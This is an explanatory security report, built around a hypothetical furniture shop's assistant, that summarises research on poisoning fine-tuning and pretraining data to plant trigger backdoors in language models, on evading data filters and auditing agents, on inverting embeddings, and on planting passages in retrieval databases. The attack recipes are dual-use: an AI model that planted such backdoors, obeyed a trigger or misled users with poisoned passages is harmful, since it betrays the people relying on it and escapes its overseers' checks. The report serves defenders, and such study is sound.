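A common objection to strict controls on prompts is that prompts should never have been secret. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, takes this view in its 2025 list for language model applications, which advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or rely on it as a security control. Users can often get a model to repeat its instructions, and they can infer many of the rules from what it refuses to do.

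OWASP advises keeping confidential material out of the prompt. If the shop's prompt contains the key to its refund tool, the shop should move the key elsewhere. If the prompt tells the assistant never to refund more than €200, the refund system should enforce the limit too, because a customer may persuade the model to ignore it. Once the shop has done both, a stranger who reads the prompt learns little that could hurt the shop. The shop might still prefer that competitors didn't copy its wording, but that commercial concern hardly justifies guarding the prompt like a database password.

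This objection is persuasive about reading prompts, and it makes the missing read logs in Langfuse and LangSmith a fairly small problem, at least for a company that has removed secrets from its prompts. A company that hasn't should probably do that first, since a read log would only show who had seen those secrets.

The objection does not apply to editing. In security, confidentiality means that only the right people can read something, and integrity means that only the right people can change it. A shop's price list is public, but strangers still shouldn't be able to rewrite it. In May 2025 xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, but publishing them would not reduce the damage done by an unauthorised edit.

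The LangSmith library flaw also shows that loss of integrity can lead to loss of confidentiality. The returns prompt might contain nothing private, but if it also sets where the application sends its requests, anyone who can edit it can read the customers' conversations. OWASP's advice to keep secrets out of the prompt would not prevent this, because the secrets are in the questions and documents sent with it. If a registry stores such settings, permission to edit a prompt can give access to customer data, just as a database password can.

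OSV's advisory tells organisations to treat prompts as "executable configuration" and to review and audit them as they would application code. This supports the sceptic's comparison of prompts to source code. But moving a label bypasses the pipeline's reviews, so a company that accepts the comparison needs the registry itself to restrict who can move the label and to record each move.

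## Experiments on tampering with fine-tuning data

IBM's security testers showed that an intruder could change a training dataset, but they did not show how many bad rows it would take to change the model. One bad row among thousands will probably have no effect, and somebody would probably notice if an attacker altered a tenth of the furniture shop's tickets. Experiments published since October 2025 suggest that a few dozen rows can be enough, at least for a simple backdoor.

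### How many poisoned examples a model needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiments on this question in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They started with pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, generally giving the larger models more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each collection. Each poisoned document contained a passage of normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

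This backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up about 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. In earlier studies, researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models much harder to attack.

The number 250 applies only to pretraining. Fine-tuning starts from a finished model and uses far less data, so Souly and colleagues tested it separately. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on a mix of ordinary questions with answers, harmful requests with refusals, and harmful requests that ended in a trigger, with harmful answers. They repeated the test on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They also taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger.

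In all these tests, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The German backdoor passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes, which is less than 0.1% of the largest dataset. The researchers also fitted a formula to the Llama results. By that formula, an attacker needs only three or four more poisoned examples when the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, but the researchers caution that other formulas could fit the same data.

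The poisoned models behaved normally without the trigger. One Llama model, trained on 1,000 examples including 100 poisoned ones, complied with 96% of the harmful requests that carried the trigger and refused every harmful request without it. It also scored higher on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning than a model fine-tuned without poisoned examples. Fine-tuning lowered both models' scores, but a company choosing between them based on these tests would have picked the poisoned one.

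The number of poisoned examples an attack needs also depends on the fine-tuning job's learning rate, which controls how far each example shifts the weights. At the lowest rate tested, the German backdoor needed 90 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 to pass 80% success. At a rate 16 times higher, it needed 20. An attacker who can edit the job's configuration as well as its data can therefore raise the learning rate and use fewer poisoned examples.

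### Poison that looks harmless

*The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) found a similar threshold with less conspicuous data. Each poisoned example paired a harmful question and a trigger word with the one-word answer "Sure", so the dataset contained no harmful answers. The attack's success levelled off after about 50 such examples, in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 rows. When the trigger appeared, the two Llama models tested often went on to answer new harmful questions in full, while GPT-3.5-turbo tended to produce the word "Sure" and stop. Someone checking only the answers in this dataset would have found nothing wrong, but a filter could have looked for the harmful questions.

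In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) fine-tuned two models to classify security alerts as malicious or benign. The training data contained 1,000 correctly labelled alerts and roughly 100 malicious alerts about a user called Alice, mislabelled as benign. In the test, both models dismissed every malicious alert about Alice.

Both poisoned models scored 82.7% on the general test, up from 18% or less before fine-tuning, so a team that compared them only with the old models would have seen a large improvement. Comparing them with a clean run would have revealed more, at least for the Llama model, which reached 96% without the poison. The evidence for Qwen3 is weaker because its clean version already dismissed 71% of Alice's alerts. The alerts were also synthetic, and the attacker controlled about one row in eleven, a far larger share than the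 German backdoor needed in the dataset of 100,000.

The equivalent at the furniture shop would be an assistant that approves any refund for customers who use a certain phrase. Nobody has published a test of that exact backdoor, but if it needed about as many rows as the others, a support agent could write them in a few days of normal work. The shop trains on its agents' replies, so the agent wouldn't need access to the training storage. An accomplice posing as a customer could send the matching questions.

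Comparing fine-tuning data to a production database understates the risk of tampering. Altering 50 customer records damages only those records, while altering 50 training rows may change how the assistant responds to anyone who knows the trigger.

### The chance of finding bad rows by reading

Suppose the shop trains on 100,000 clean tickets and somebody has added 250 bad ones. This is more than the German backdoor needed, so it should be a fairly easy case for the defender. Before the job starts, a manager reads 500 rows chosen at random. Each row has about a 99.75% chance of being clean, so she has about a 29% chance (0.9975^500) of seeing no bad rows.

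With fewer bad rows, her chances get much worse:

| Bad rows added to 100,000 clean ones | Chance that a 500-row review misses them all | Rows to read for a 95% chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 78% | About 5,800 |
| 90 | 64% | About 3,300 |
| 250 | 29% | About 1,200 |

These figures assume that the reviewer recognises a bad row when she sees it. But a poisoned ticket might be a complaint about a scratched table that ends with an odd word and gets a generous refund, and genuine tickets can have those features too. If she recognised only one bad row in ten, her chance of missing the tampering in the 250-row case would rise from 29% to about 88%.

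### Filters that check every row

A program can check all 100,000 rows instead of a sample, but it still has to recognize which rows have been tampered with. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) tested two common filters. One looks for unusually frequent words, and the other asks a language model to pick out suspicious rows. Both worked well on a standard backdoor with an odd trigger word.

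The researchers then tested the filters on a subtler form of data poisoning. They told a "teacher" model to love a particular subject, such as the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to everyday questions. They deleted every answer with a detectable reference to the subject. Models trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference, even though the data looked like ordinary trivia and household advice.

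In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) proposed a filter that calculates how each row would change the model's weights and ignores the row's wording. Poisoned rows tend to change the weights in more directions than clean ones do, because the model has to learn both the normal task and the backdoor from them. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested an older method that flags text with high perplexity, which is text that a language model predicts poorly.

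| Source | Filter | Poison | Poisoned rows caught | Clean rows wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draganov and colleagues | Unusual words | Odd trigger word | 100% | 0% |
| Draganov and colleagues | Unusual words | Hidden preference | 4.1–5.1% | 3.6% |
| Draganov and colleagues | Language model as judge | Odd trigger word | 100% | 6% |
| Draganov and colleagues | Language model as judge | Hidden preference | 0.1–1.2% | 7.8% |
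| Zhao and colleagues | Effect on weights | Four known trigger types | 100% | About 3% on average, up to 11% |
| *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | High perplexity | Poisoned benchmark data | 0–2.8% | Under 5% |

The first two filters did little or no better against the hidden preference than flagging rows at random. Even a judge model given an exact description of the attack caught at most 5.8% of the poisoned rows. But this attack needs far more access than the German backdoor. Its success depended on the percentage of poisoned rows, so 2,000 in a dataset of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in 10,000. Souly and colleagues' finding that a roughly fixed number of poisoned samples is enough therefore doesn't hold for every kind of poisoning. An insider who slips in 50 rows would achieve little with this method, but a supplier who sells the shop a whole dataset could use it.

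The weight-based filter has the best results and is practical to run. At 20 to 50 milliseconds per row, it could check 100,000 tickets in under an hour and a half. It would also flag roughly 3,000 clean tickets, few enough for the shop to discard. But all four attacks in the main tests trained the model to add a malicious link to its answers, and the poison always made up at least 1% of the data. Fifty bad rows in 100,000 would be only 0.05%. Zhao and colleagues also tried one way of evading the filter, which failed, and left stronger ones for later work.

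The perplexity filter failed because the poisoned rows were easier to predict than the clean ones. Flagging unusually predictable text would have worked much better on two of the three datasets, but a defender would have had to know that beforehand.

Filtering can also miss enough poisoned examples for a backdoor to keep working. *SafeTune* (2026) studies models that write code for hardware designs. Filtering the dataset lowered the backdoor's success rate only from 94% to 91% in one model and from 96% to 94% in another.

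### Auditing the job and the finished model

A defender who also has the model can test suspicions about the data. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an AI agent access to a job's dataset and to the model before and after fine-tuning, and asked it for a risk score. The agent could, for example, spot a possible trigger in the data, try it on both models and compare the answers. They tested the agent on eight harmful jobs with datasets that basic content moderation could not catch, and on five harmless jobs.

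The agent detected 56.2% of the harmful jobs at a false alarm rate of 1%. At the same false alarm rate, it detected 23.1% with the dataset alone and 1.4% when it could only question the models. The false alarm rate is a rough estimate because it comes from 100 audits of only five harmless jobs. Some of the high scores for harmless jobs were partly justified, because ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's refusals.

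For a provider that runs 10,000 customer jobs a month, a 1% false-alarm rate would mean about 100 false alarms a month. The furniture shop runs one job a month, so it would get a false alarm about once in eight years. It could accept a higher rate but would gain little, since the agent detected only 60.1% of harmful jobs at a 5% rate. The agent was also looking for models that give dangerous answers, such as instructions for crimes, so it might not classify an assistant that approves too many refunds as a safety problem.

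Sometimes a company has only the finished model, because a contractor did the fine-tuning. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) tested whether a language model could review the changed weights. A script summarised the changes on one page, and the reviewing model compared this summary with a short description of what the fine-tuning was meant to do. It flagged 40 of the 47 models that had a backdoor redirecting web requests in generated code, and 7 of the 320 clean models.

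Those results apply to models in which fine-tuning had changed all the main layers. When Bulut tried the same method on 48 backdoored adapters, which are what the shop's job produces, it detected none of them. When Bulut instead ran the original and fine-tuned models on six sample tasks and listed the words that had become more likely, the reviewing model used that list to flag 41 of the 48. All of these experiments used a very small model, with 270 million parameters, and Bulut did not test an attacker who knew about the check.

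### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Souly and colleagues studied simple backdoors, and the models they fine-tuned are now old. Larger models may not be safer, since Draganov and colleagues found that their attack worked on more subjects as the model grew from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters.

It is less clear how long a backdoor lasts. Souly and colleagues put the poisoned rows at the start of a Llama fine-tuning run and followed them with up to 100,000 clean ones, which almost removed the backdoor. For the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, about 100 corrective examples brought the success rate below 30%. Those examples taught the model to answer German questions in English, which required knowing which behaviour to correct. The researchers did not test a backdoor against the full training that a company would normally give a model after pretraining.

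This offers the furniture shop little reassurance, because its monthly job is the last training before release. Bad tickets would be scattered among the good ones, which was the most effective arrangement for the attacker in the Llama experiments.

Poisoned data can also enter a model's training before a company receives the model. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effects of such data would survive a more realistic sequence of later training. They pretrained models of three sizes on text that was 0.1% poison, then used three stages of clean training to turn them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands. The poison taught the models to download and run an attacker's program when a trigger appeared in their input.

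The backdoor survived all three stages. When the trigger was an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name, the largest model, at 4 billion parameters, produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test prompts. The smallest did so for 13.1%. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the largest model's figure was only 10.5%, so survival depends heavily on the design of the attack.

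The attacker in the main experiment also controlled about 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. When the attacker controlled a smaller share of the data, equivalent to about 500,000 tokens, the largest model still sometimes produced the command.

### What a record of changes adds

A log of changes to the training data can help an investigator even if it doesn't show which rows are poisoned. Suppose the manager who reads 500 tickets finds one that looks wrong. If the log shows that a marketing team account added that row on Tuesday night, along with 249 others, she can remove the whole batch, retrain the adapter and find out who was using the account. Without the log, she would have no quick way to find the other 249 rows. An alert on Tuesday that a marketing account had started editing training data could have helped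 even more.

This works only if the log records changes to individual rows. Many logs would show only that someone had replaced the training file, and an investigator would then need the old copy to find the differences. If a support agent had written the bad replies, the training storage's log would show the monthly ticket-export program as the source. The ticket system would have the agent's name, but the shop could find it only if the export kept each ticket's number.

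A log is much less useful when an authorised person submits a harmful dataset. The attackers Egler and colleagues study are ordinary customers of a fine-tuning service who upload their own files, so the log would show an authorised user doing something the service allows. It would help identify the customer only after an audit of the data or the model had found signs of an attack.

If a purchased dataset or the base model was already poisoned when an employee downloaded it, the shop's log would contain only one entry, a genuine record of the download. The tampering would have happened earlier, on someone else's computers.

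## Experiments on reading and altering embeddings

The furniture shop's assistant also looks things up in a vector database, which holds each passage next to its embedding. Anyone who copies that database can read the passages, as CodeWall's agent could with the document chunks behind McKinsey's Lilli. But some companies send an outside search service only the embeddings and keep the text themselves, because they assume nobody can read a list of numbers. Embeddings also end up without their text in caches, backups and traffic between services.

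Embedding inversion means recovering a text from its embedding. Researchers have shown that it works well on short texts, less well on long ones, and better when the attacker can also use the embedding model.

### How vec2text recovers a text

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, introduced vec2text, the method behind most of the later experiments. The attacker has a stolen embedding and can send any text to the embedding model that produced it. One language model looks at the stolen embedding and guesses a text. The attacker embeds that guess, which shows how far off it is and in what direction. A second model, the corrector, uses this information to revise the guess, and the attacker repeats the step:

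xₜ₊₁ ~ p(x | e, êₜ, e − êₜ, xₜ), where êₜ = φ(xₜ)

- e is the stolen embedding.
- φ is the embedding model, which turns a text into an embedding.
- xₜ is the guess after t corrections, so x₀ is the first model's guess.
- êₜ is the embedding of that guess, and e − êₜ is its difference from the stolen embedding.
- p is the probability that the corrector gives to each possible text x, and "~" means that the attacker takes the next guess, xₜ₊₁, from the texts it rates as probable.

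In their most thorough search, Morris and colleagues kept several guesses in each round and dropped those whose embeddings were furthest from e. They measured closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. In one example, the hidden text was a sentence about a German glass artist. The first guess had his name right but his birth date and birthplace wrong, and scored 0.85. By the fourth round, every character was right and the score was 1.00. An attacker who has never seen the original can therefore tell when a guess is correct.

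Vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages exactly from embeddings made by GTR-base, an open model. With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, it recovered 60.9% of texts of about 32 tokens but only 8.0% of texts of about 81 tokens. When Morris and colleagues tested it on clinical notes containing invented patient names, it recovered only 26% of the notes exactly but 89% of the full names, so a thief may get the sensitive part of a text without getting all of it.

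The 92% figure that people still quote comes from one older model, short texts and the most thorough search. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated that test with the published attack models and got 94%. The results were weaker on several collections of unfamiliar text, perhaps because the researchers had different versions of the attack models. An attack model built for texts of up to 128 tokens recovered only 4.8% of 32-token texts, so an attacker may need a separate model for short texts.

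Seputis and colleagues also embedded passwords from a real leak. One attack model recovered 36% of the easy passwords, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones, although nobody had trained it on passwords. The other recovered none. Each password was embedded on its own, so the test doesn't show how often an attacker could recover a password a customer had pasted into a support ticket.

### Tests on commercial embedding models

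In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained vec2text to attack the embedding model GTR-base and two commercial ones, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed. They tested 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories and counted a recovery as exact if it matched the original, ignoring capitalization and spacing.

| Texts recovered exactly | OpenAI | Mistral | GTR-base |
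|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short code snippets | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The health-related texts were questions and requests that people had typed, not patient records. Many probably followed a common pattern, such as asking for the symptoms of a disease, which would make them easier to guess. Elaasar and Lopes did not test the attack without the embedding, so some of the 47.4% may come from the language model's ability to predict what people typically ask.

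Each attack was trained only once. With 800 texts, sampling error could move the 47.4% by about 3.5 percentage points either way, and a second training run might move it further. The attack made at most five corrections and kept only one guess at a time, so an attacker who made more corrections or kept more guesses would probably recover more. The ranking of the three models might also change under a different attack.

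Inexact recoveries can still reveal a lot. In one example, a question about the early warning signs of type 2 diabetes in adults came back as a question about its symptoms and treatment, which would still show what was worrying the person who asked. Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often names, numbers or other sensitive details survived. Recovery was worse for code, and a two-argument Python function came back broken.

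For the furniture shop, the texts closest to these are its customers' questions. A question about returning a mattress is about 60 to 80 characters long, and the application embeds every question it receives. If it caches those embeddings, they may be easier to invert than the embeddings of the help articles, whose passages are usually much longer. Morris and colleagues did not test texts longer than 128 tokens, and at that length their method recovered many of the words but rarely the whole passage.

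The attack on OpenAI's model took about 62 hours of training on five graphics processors, which a determined criminal could afford. After that, each text took about four seconds on one processor, so an attacker could work through 10,000 short texts in about half a day.

### What an attacker needs besides the embeddings

Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026), in *Embedding Inference Attack*, compared what six inversion attacks require. All of them start with a stolen embedding.

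| Attack | Queries to the embedding model | Further material | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2text | Yes | Many texts with their embeddings | Yes |
| GEIA | Yes | Texts similar to the victim's, with their embeddings | Yes |
| ALGEN | Yes | A few of the victim's embeddings | Yes |
| TEIA | No | A few leaked texts with their embeddings | Yes |
| ZSInvert | Yes | None | No |
| Zero2Text | Yes | None | No |

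An attacker can produce training data for vec2text by sending public web pages to the embedding model. TEIA is the only one of these attacks that works without querying the model, and its results are modest. On one set of OpenAI embeddings, its reconstructions scored 0.22 out of 1 for overlap with the original wording.

Queries help because they show the attacker how close each guess is. Morris and colleagues trained one version of their corrector without the embeddings of its own guesses. After 50 rounds, this version had recovered 4.2% of the texts exactly, compared with 52.0% for the version that had them.

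If the shop uses OpenAI's embedding model, it can't stop an attacker from making those queries, because anyone can open an OpenAI account. The attacker's calls would not appear in the shop's logs either. The shop can protect itself only by keeping its stored embeddings from being stolen.

A company with a private embedding model is safer, because an attacker would have to call the model, steal it or find leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. Elaasar and Lopes trained their attacks on about 8.8 million passages. Anyone who sent that many to a private service would be easy to spot if the company logged and reviewed the calls. ZSInvert and Zero2Text need no training, so they would probably be harder to notice. If a vector database stores text next to embeddings, a thief who copies it also gets matching pairs, which could help them read embeddings stored elsewhere, such as the cached questions.

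Keeping the model's name secret offers little protection. Raelijohn and colleagues assumed an attacker who could query a search system and see which documents it returned, but not their order or scores. The attacker runs the same queries through several candidate models on a copy of the same documents and rules out any model that returns a different set. With 13 candidates and three documents per answer, 1,249 of 7,433 automatically written questions could each identify the right model, and strings of random letters also worked.

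This method requires a copy of the documents and a list of candidate models that includes the right one. The shop's help articles are public but its tickets and wiki are not, so an attacker could not reproduce its search results exactly.

The system can also leave out documents whose similarity to the question falls below a threshold. At a threshold of 0.60, the number of questions that identified the model fell from 1,249 to 194, and the random strings stopped working. The effect on search varied greatly between models. One model still found 98% of the relevant documents among its first 1,000 results, another dropped from 97% to 82%, and a third dropped from 54% to 2%.

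### Defences for stored embeddings

The simplest defence is to add a small random amount to every number in an embedding. Nearby embeddings mostly stay near each other, so search still works, but vec2text depends on fine differences that the noise hides. Morris and colleagues found that a noise level of 0.01 ruined most reconstructions and cut search quality by only 2%, but at 0.1 search stopped working.

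Their attacker had trained on embeddings without noise. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) explain in *Denoising-Aware Inversion* why noise is so effective against such an attacker. The stolen embedding and the embedding of the attacker's guess each have their own noise, so the difference between them contains both. A GTR-base embedding has 768 numbers and a vector length of 1. At a noise level of 0.01, the noise in the difference has a typical length of about 0.39, which is much larger than the corrections an attacker needs once the guess is nearly right.

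Wang and colleagues then trained a network to remove noise from both embeddings before the corrector compared them. The network was trained without clean embeddings and needed only the noise level, which an attacker can estimate to within about 1% by embedding the same text ten times. Their attack scored 49 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences. Ordinary vec2text scored 19 when retrained on noisy embeddings and 63 on clean embeddings, so noise protects much less against an attacker who expects it.

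The shop could accidentally weaken this defence further by adding fresh noise to the embeddings of the same help articles every night. A thief with ten nightly backups could then average the ten versions of each embedding and cut the noise to about a third.

Seputis and colleagues tested rounding, which stores each number in an embedding as one of 256 values. On five datasets, rounding barely affected search, but it lowered the BLEU scores of text reconstructed from the embeddings from 36–63 to 16–27. They warned that an attacker could train on rounded embeddings. That warning is more serious because Wang and colleagues succeeded against embeddings protected with noise.

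*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposed replacing a document's embedding with embeddings of questions the document could answer. A language model writes the questions, and the database stores the embeddings of ten of them, with a record of which document they lead to. Someone who inverts one of these embeddings gets a question about the document instead of the document.

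| Defence | Shared wording, undefended and defended | Search score, undefended and defended | Shared wording when the attacker adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of 0.01 (Morris and colleagues) | BLEU 80 and 10 | 0.302 and 0.296 | BLEU 49 in Wang and colleagues' test |
| Noise of 0.1 (Morris and colleagues) | BLEU 80 and 0.1 | 0.302 and 0.002 | Not tested |
| Rounding, on one dataset (Seputis and colleagues) | BLEU 59 and 19 | 0.281 and 0.281 | Not tested |
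| Shadow queries, average of ten datasets (Feng and colleagues) | ROUGE-1 91 and 27 | 0.431 and 0.415 | ROUGE-1 34 |

ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, so its scores are generally higher than BLEU's and the two aren't comparable. The search score ranges from 0 to 1 and rises when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results.

Shadow queries held up best against an attacker who knew about the defence. They reduced search quality only slightly on average, but on one dataset the score fell from 0.412 to 0.337. They also require ten embeddings for each document, and the questions themselves can reveal information, since a thief who recovers "How do I dispute an invoice from a supplier?" has learned something about the shop's wiki. Feng and colleagues cut every document to 32 tokens to suit the attack, so the results provide little evidence about longer passages.

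*Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) describes a way to add noise mainly to the parts of an embedding related to whatever the user has defined as sensitive. On six datasets, embeddings protected this way leaked less information and stayed more useful than those protected by two established noise methods. A company using this method has to decide in advance what is sensitive, which is hard with support tickets because customers write whatever they like.

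None of these defences would help the shop at present, because its database stores the passages next to the embeddings. The shop would first have to move the text to a separate system with its own access rules. Even then, the evidence supports Elaasar and Lopes's advice that stored embeddings need access controls and retention rules suited to the text they came from. Embeddings of public help articles would need very little protection, while those of tickets would need the same protection as the ticket archive.

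### Changing what a search returns

*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 152 papers, sets out two conditions that a passage planted in a vector database must meet to change an assistant's answers. The passage must be similar enough to the target question to appear in the search results, and it must lead the model to give the answer the attacker wants.

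The similarity condition is easier to meet than it sounds because many systems return a fixed number of passages, however poor the match. When Raelijohn and colleagues typed random letters into AnythingLLM, an open-source application for searching documents, the search still returned passages, though the language model generally refused to answer. A planted passage therefore only has to match a question better than the genuine ones do, which an attacker can arrange by copying the way customers phrase the question.

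A false passage can probably mislead the model more easily about one company than about general knowledge. A model trained on thousands of pages about Paris may not repeat a passage's claim that the city is in Spain, but its training included nothing about the shop's returns policy. If the search also returns the genuine policy, the model receives two conflicting passages and could follow either.

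The attacker may not need access to the database. The shop's generator reads resolved tickets every night, and customers write those tickets. A customer could describe a false returns policy in a complaint and wait for an agent to close the ticket, after which the generator would copy the text into the database. Unlike poisoned fine-tuning data, the passage would take effect the next morning without retraining. It would also be easier to remove, since the shop could simply delete it once somebody found it.

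An attacker with write access can also leave every passage intact and change only the embeddings. Feng and colleagues showed how this would work in an experiment designed as a defence. They replaced every document's embedding with embeddings of other texts, and searches still found the right documents about as often as before. The search matched the question to an embedding and returned the document recorded for it, even if the embedding came from a different text.

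An attacker could use the same mechanism to attach the embedding of a common question about mattresses to the shop's returns policy from 2019. The old policy is a genuine document, so an employee reading the passages would find nothing forged. The attacker could also hide the current policy by giving it an embedding far from that of any customer's question. The crudest way to do this is to add noise, as Morris and colleagues did in their test. A noise level of 0.1 left every text intact but cut the search score from 0.302 to 0.002.

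The shop could detect such changes cheaply by embedding its passages again and comparing the results with those in the database. Morris and colleagues put the cost of embedding five million 70-token documents at $35 in 2023. But some of the privacy defences make this harder. With added noise, the two embeddings never match exactly, though a swapped one should still stand out. With shadow queries, the shop would have to keep the generated questions, which reveal what the documents are about.

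### The generator reads the text anyway

An embedding generator has to read the original text to embed it, and noise, rounding and shadow queries all come after that step.

Even with a perfect defence against inversion, someone who takes over the shop's embedding generator can therefore read the internal wiki and the resolved tickets in full, without training an attack model or guessing at the text. The same account can write to the vector database, so the attacker can also carry out every kind of tampering described above.

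Some defences increase the number of systems that receive the text. To produce shadow queries, the shop would have to send every passage to a language model as well as the embedding model. If outside companies ran both, the text of the wiki page on supplier disputes would leave the shop twice before the database stored its embedding.

The length limits in the inversion experiments are therefore reassuring only about stolen embeddings. A thief who had only the embeddings of long wiki pages might recover scattered words. A thief with the embedding generator's login could open the pages themselves, and the log would show access by an account that reads those pages every night.

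## Measurements of how AI pipelines are configured and logged

The furniture shop has a log of who read its wiki pages only if somebody turned on logging, and somebody may have given its embedding generator permission to read more than it needs. Several cloud security companies have counted how often their customers leave settings like these in a risky state.

Those customers aren't a random sample, and the bias could go either way. They care enough about security to pay for it, but some probably bought the product because they knew their settings were bad. The counts also measure bad settings rather than breaches, and many of the companies included may never have lost anything.

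### Tenable's figures from 2025

Four figures in Tenable's *Research Reveals Popular AI Tools Used in Cloud Environments are Highly Vulnerable* (2025) concern the places where companies prepare and train models:

- 14% of organisations using Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for building on ready-made models, had not explicitly blocked public access to at least one bucket of training data.
- 5% of them had at least one overly permissive training bucket.
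- 91% of SageMaker users had at least one notebook with root access, meaning full control of the machine it runs on.
- 77% of organisations with Vertex AI notebooks had at least one that used an overprivileged default service account.

All four figures include a company if at least one of its buckets or notebooks has the bad setting, so companies with more of them are more likely to be counted. Suppose each notebook has a 10% chance of a bad setting, independently of the others. A company with one notebook has a 10% chance of being counted, while a company with twenty has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20). The 91% is the share of companies with at least one notebook that allows root access, not the share of notebooks that do. The share of notebooks may well be high too, because SageMaker turns root access on by default.

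According to Tenable's *Cloud AI Risk Report 2025* (2025), a quarter of AWS users had set up SageMaker, so the 91% of SageMaker users made up about 23% of all AWS users.

The four settings also differ in how much they would help an attacker. An explicit block keeps a bucket private even if somebody later writes a careless access rule. The 14% had left it off at least once, though a bucket without the block isn't necessarily public. The 5% is more worrying because those buckets already gave too much access.

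Root access may matter least, even though it sounds the worst, because it gives someone control of only one machine. Whether they can also open the ticket archive depends on the notebook's execution role. The Vertex AI figure covers that kind of identity, so it is a better indicator of the risk to a company's data.

### Newer figures

Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026) counts organisations with overprivileged roles that AWS's AI services can assume. Its AI data runs to December 2025, according to *Tenable warns AI adoption is outpacing governance as cloud exposure risks surge* (Doyle, 2026). Tenable's summaries of the report don't update the figures for training buckets or Vertex AI notebooks.

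Two other vendors have more recent data. Orca Security's *2026 State of AI Security Report* (2026) covers the production environments of more than 1,200 customers in the second quarter of 2026. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) mostly uses September 2026 data from thousands of organisations that buy its monitoring software.

| Finding | Share of organisations | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Overprivileged roles that AWS's AI services can assume | 18% | Tenable |
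| Root access on a SageMaker notebook | 75.8% of SageMaker users | Orca Security |
| Administrator rights in the AWS account on a SageMaker notebook | 6.3% of SageMaker users | Orca Security |
| Login by key still enabled on Azure OpenAI | 94.1% of Azure OpenAI users | Orca Security |
| At least one AI key in an insecure place | 29.5% of AI adopters | Orca Security |
| Ready-made long-lived keys left active on Azure's AI services | 97% of users of those services | Datadog |

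The figures depend heavily on what a vendor chooses to count, as the second and third rows show. About three-quarters of SageMaker users allow root access on a notebook, but only about one in sixteen has a notebook that could be used to take over the whole AWS account.

Orca Security's figure for root access was 98% in its 2024 report, so its customers seem to have improved. The three numbers don't form a trend, because Tenable's 91% from 2025, which falls between Orca's two figures, comes from different customers.

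Some of Orca Security's headline figures appear inconsistent with the rest of its report. Orca reports that 80% of SageMaker users have all five insecure defaults, but its breakdown lists one default, an older and weaker way for a machine to obtain its credentials, at only 47.9% of users. If the breakdown covers the same five defaults, at most 47.9% of users can have all of them. The report also gives two figures for the share of SageMaker users with a predictable bucket name, 86% and 92.9%. The figures for individual settings are probably more reliable than the headline figures.

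At least for encryption, Orca Security's customers take much more care with models in production than with the notebooks where they experiment with data. Cloud providers encrypt stored data with their own keys by default, but customers can choose to use a key they control, which also gives them a record of its use. Orca found that 98.4% of SageMaker notebooks lacked such a key, compared with 8.3% of the configurations for serving live models.

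Many job identities also remain after the jobs end. In Tenable's *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap* (2026), 73% of SageMaker roles and 70% of Bedrock agent roles were inactive. These percentages count individual roles rather than organisations with at least one such role. An old SageMaker role may still have the broad permissions that AWS no longer gives new ones. Tenable adds that companies rarely audit the overprivileged roles, but it gives no figure.

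### Keys on runners

Datadog also measured how organisations that use GitHub Actions log their pipelines in to the cloud. Runners can use a long-lived key or keyless authentication, in which the runner proves which pipeline it belongs to and receives credentials that soon expire. On AWS, 46% of organisations still used long-lived keys for at least some pipelines, compared with 78% on Google Cloud and 95% on Azure.

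This is better evidence than most of the settings above because Datadog counted actual logins. But it found them in logs that customers had sent to it, so the count excludes companies that don't collect their logs, and those companies are unlikely to be more careful with their keys.

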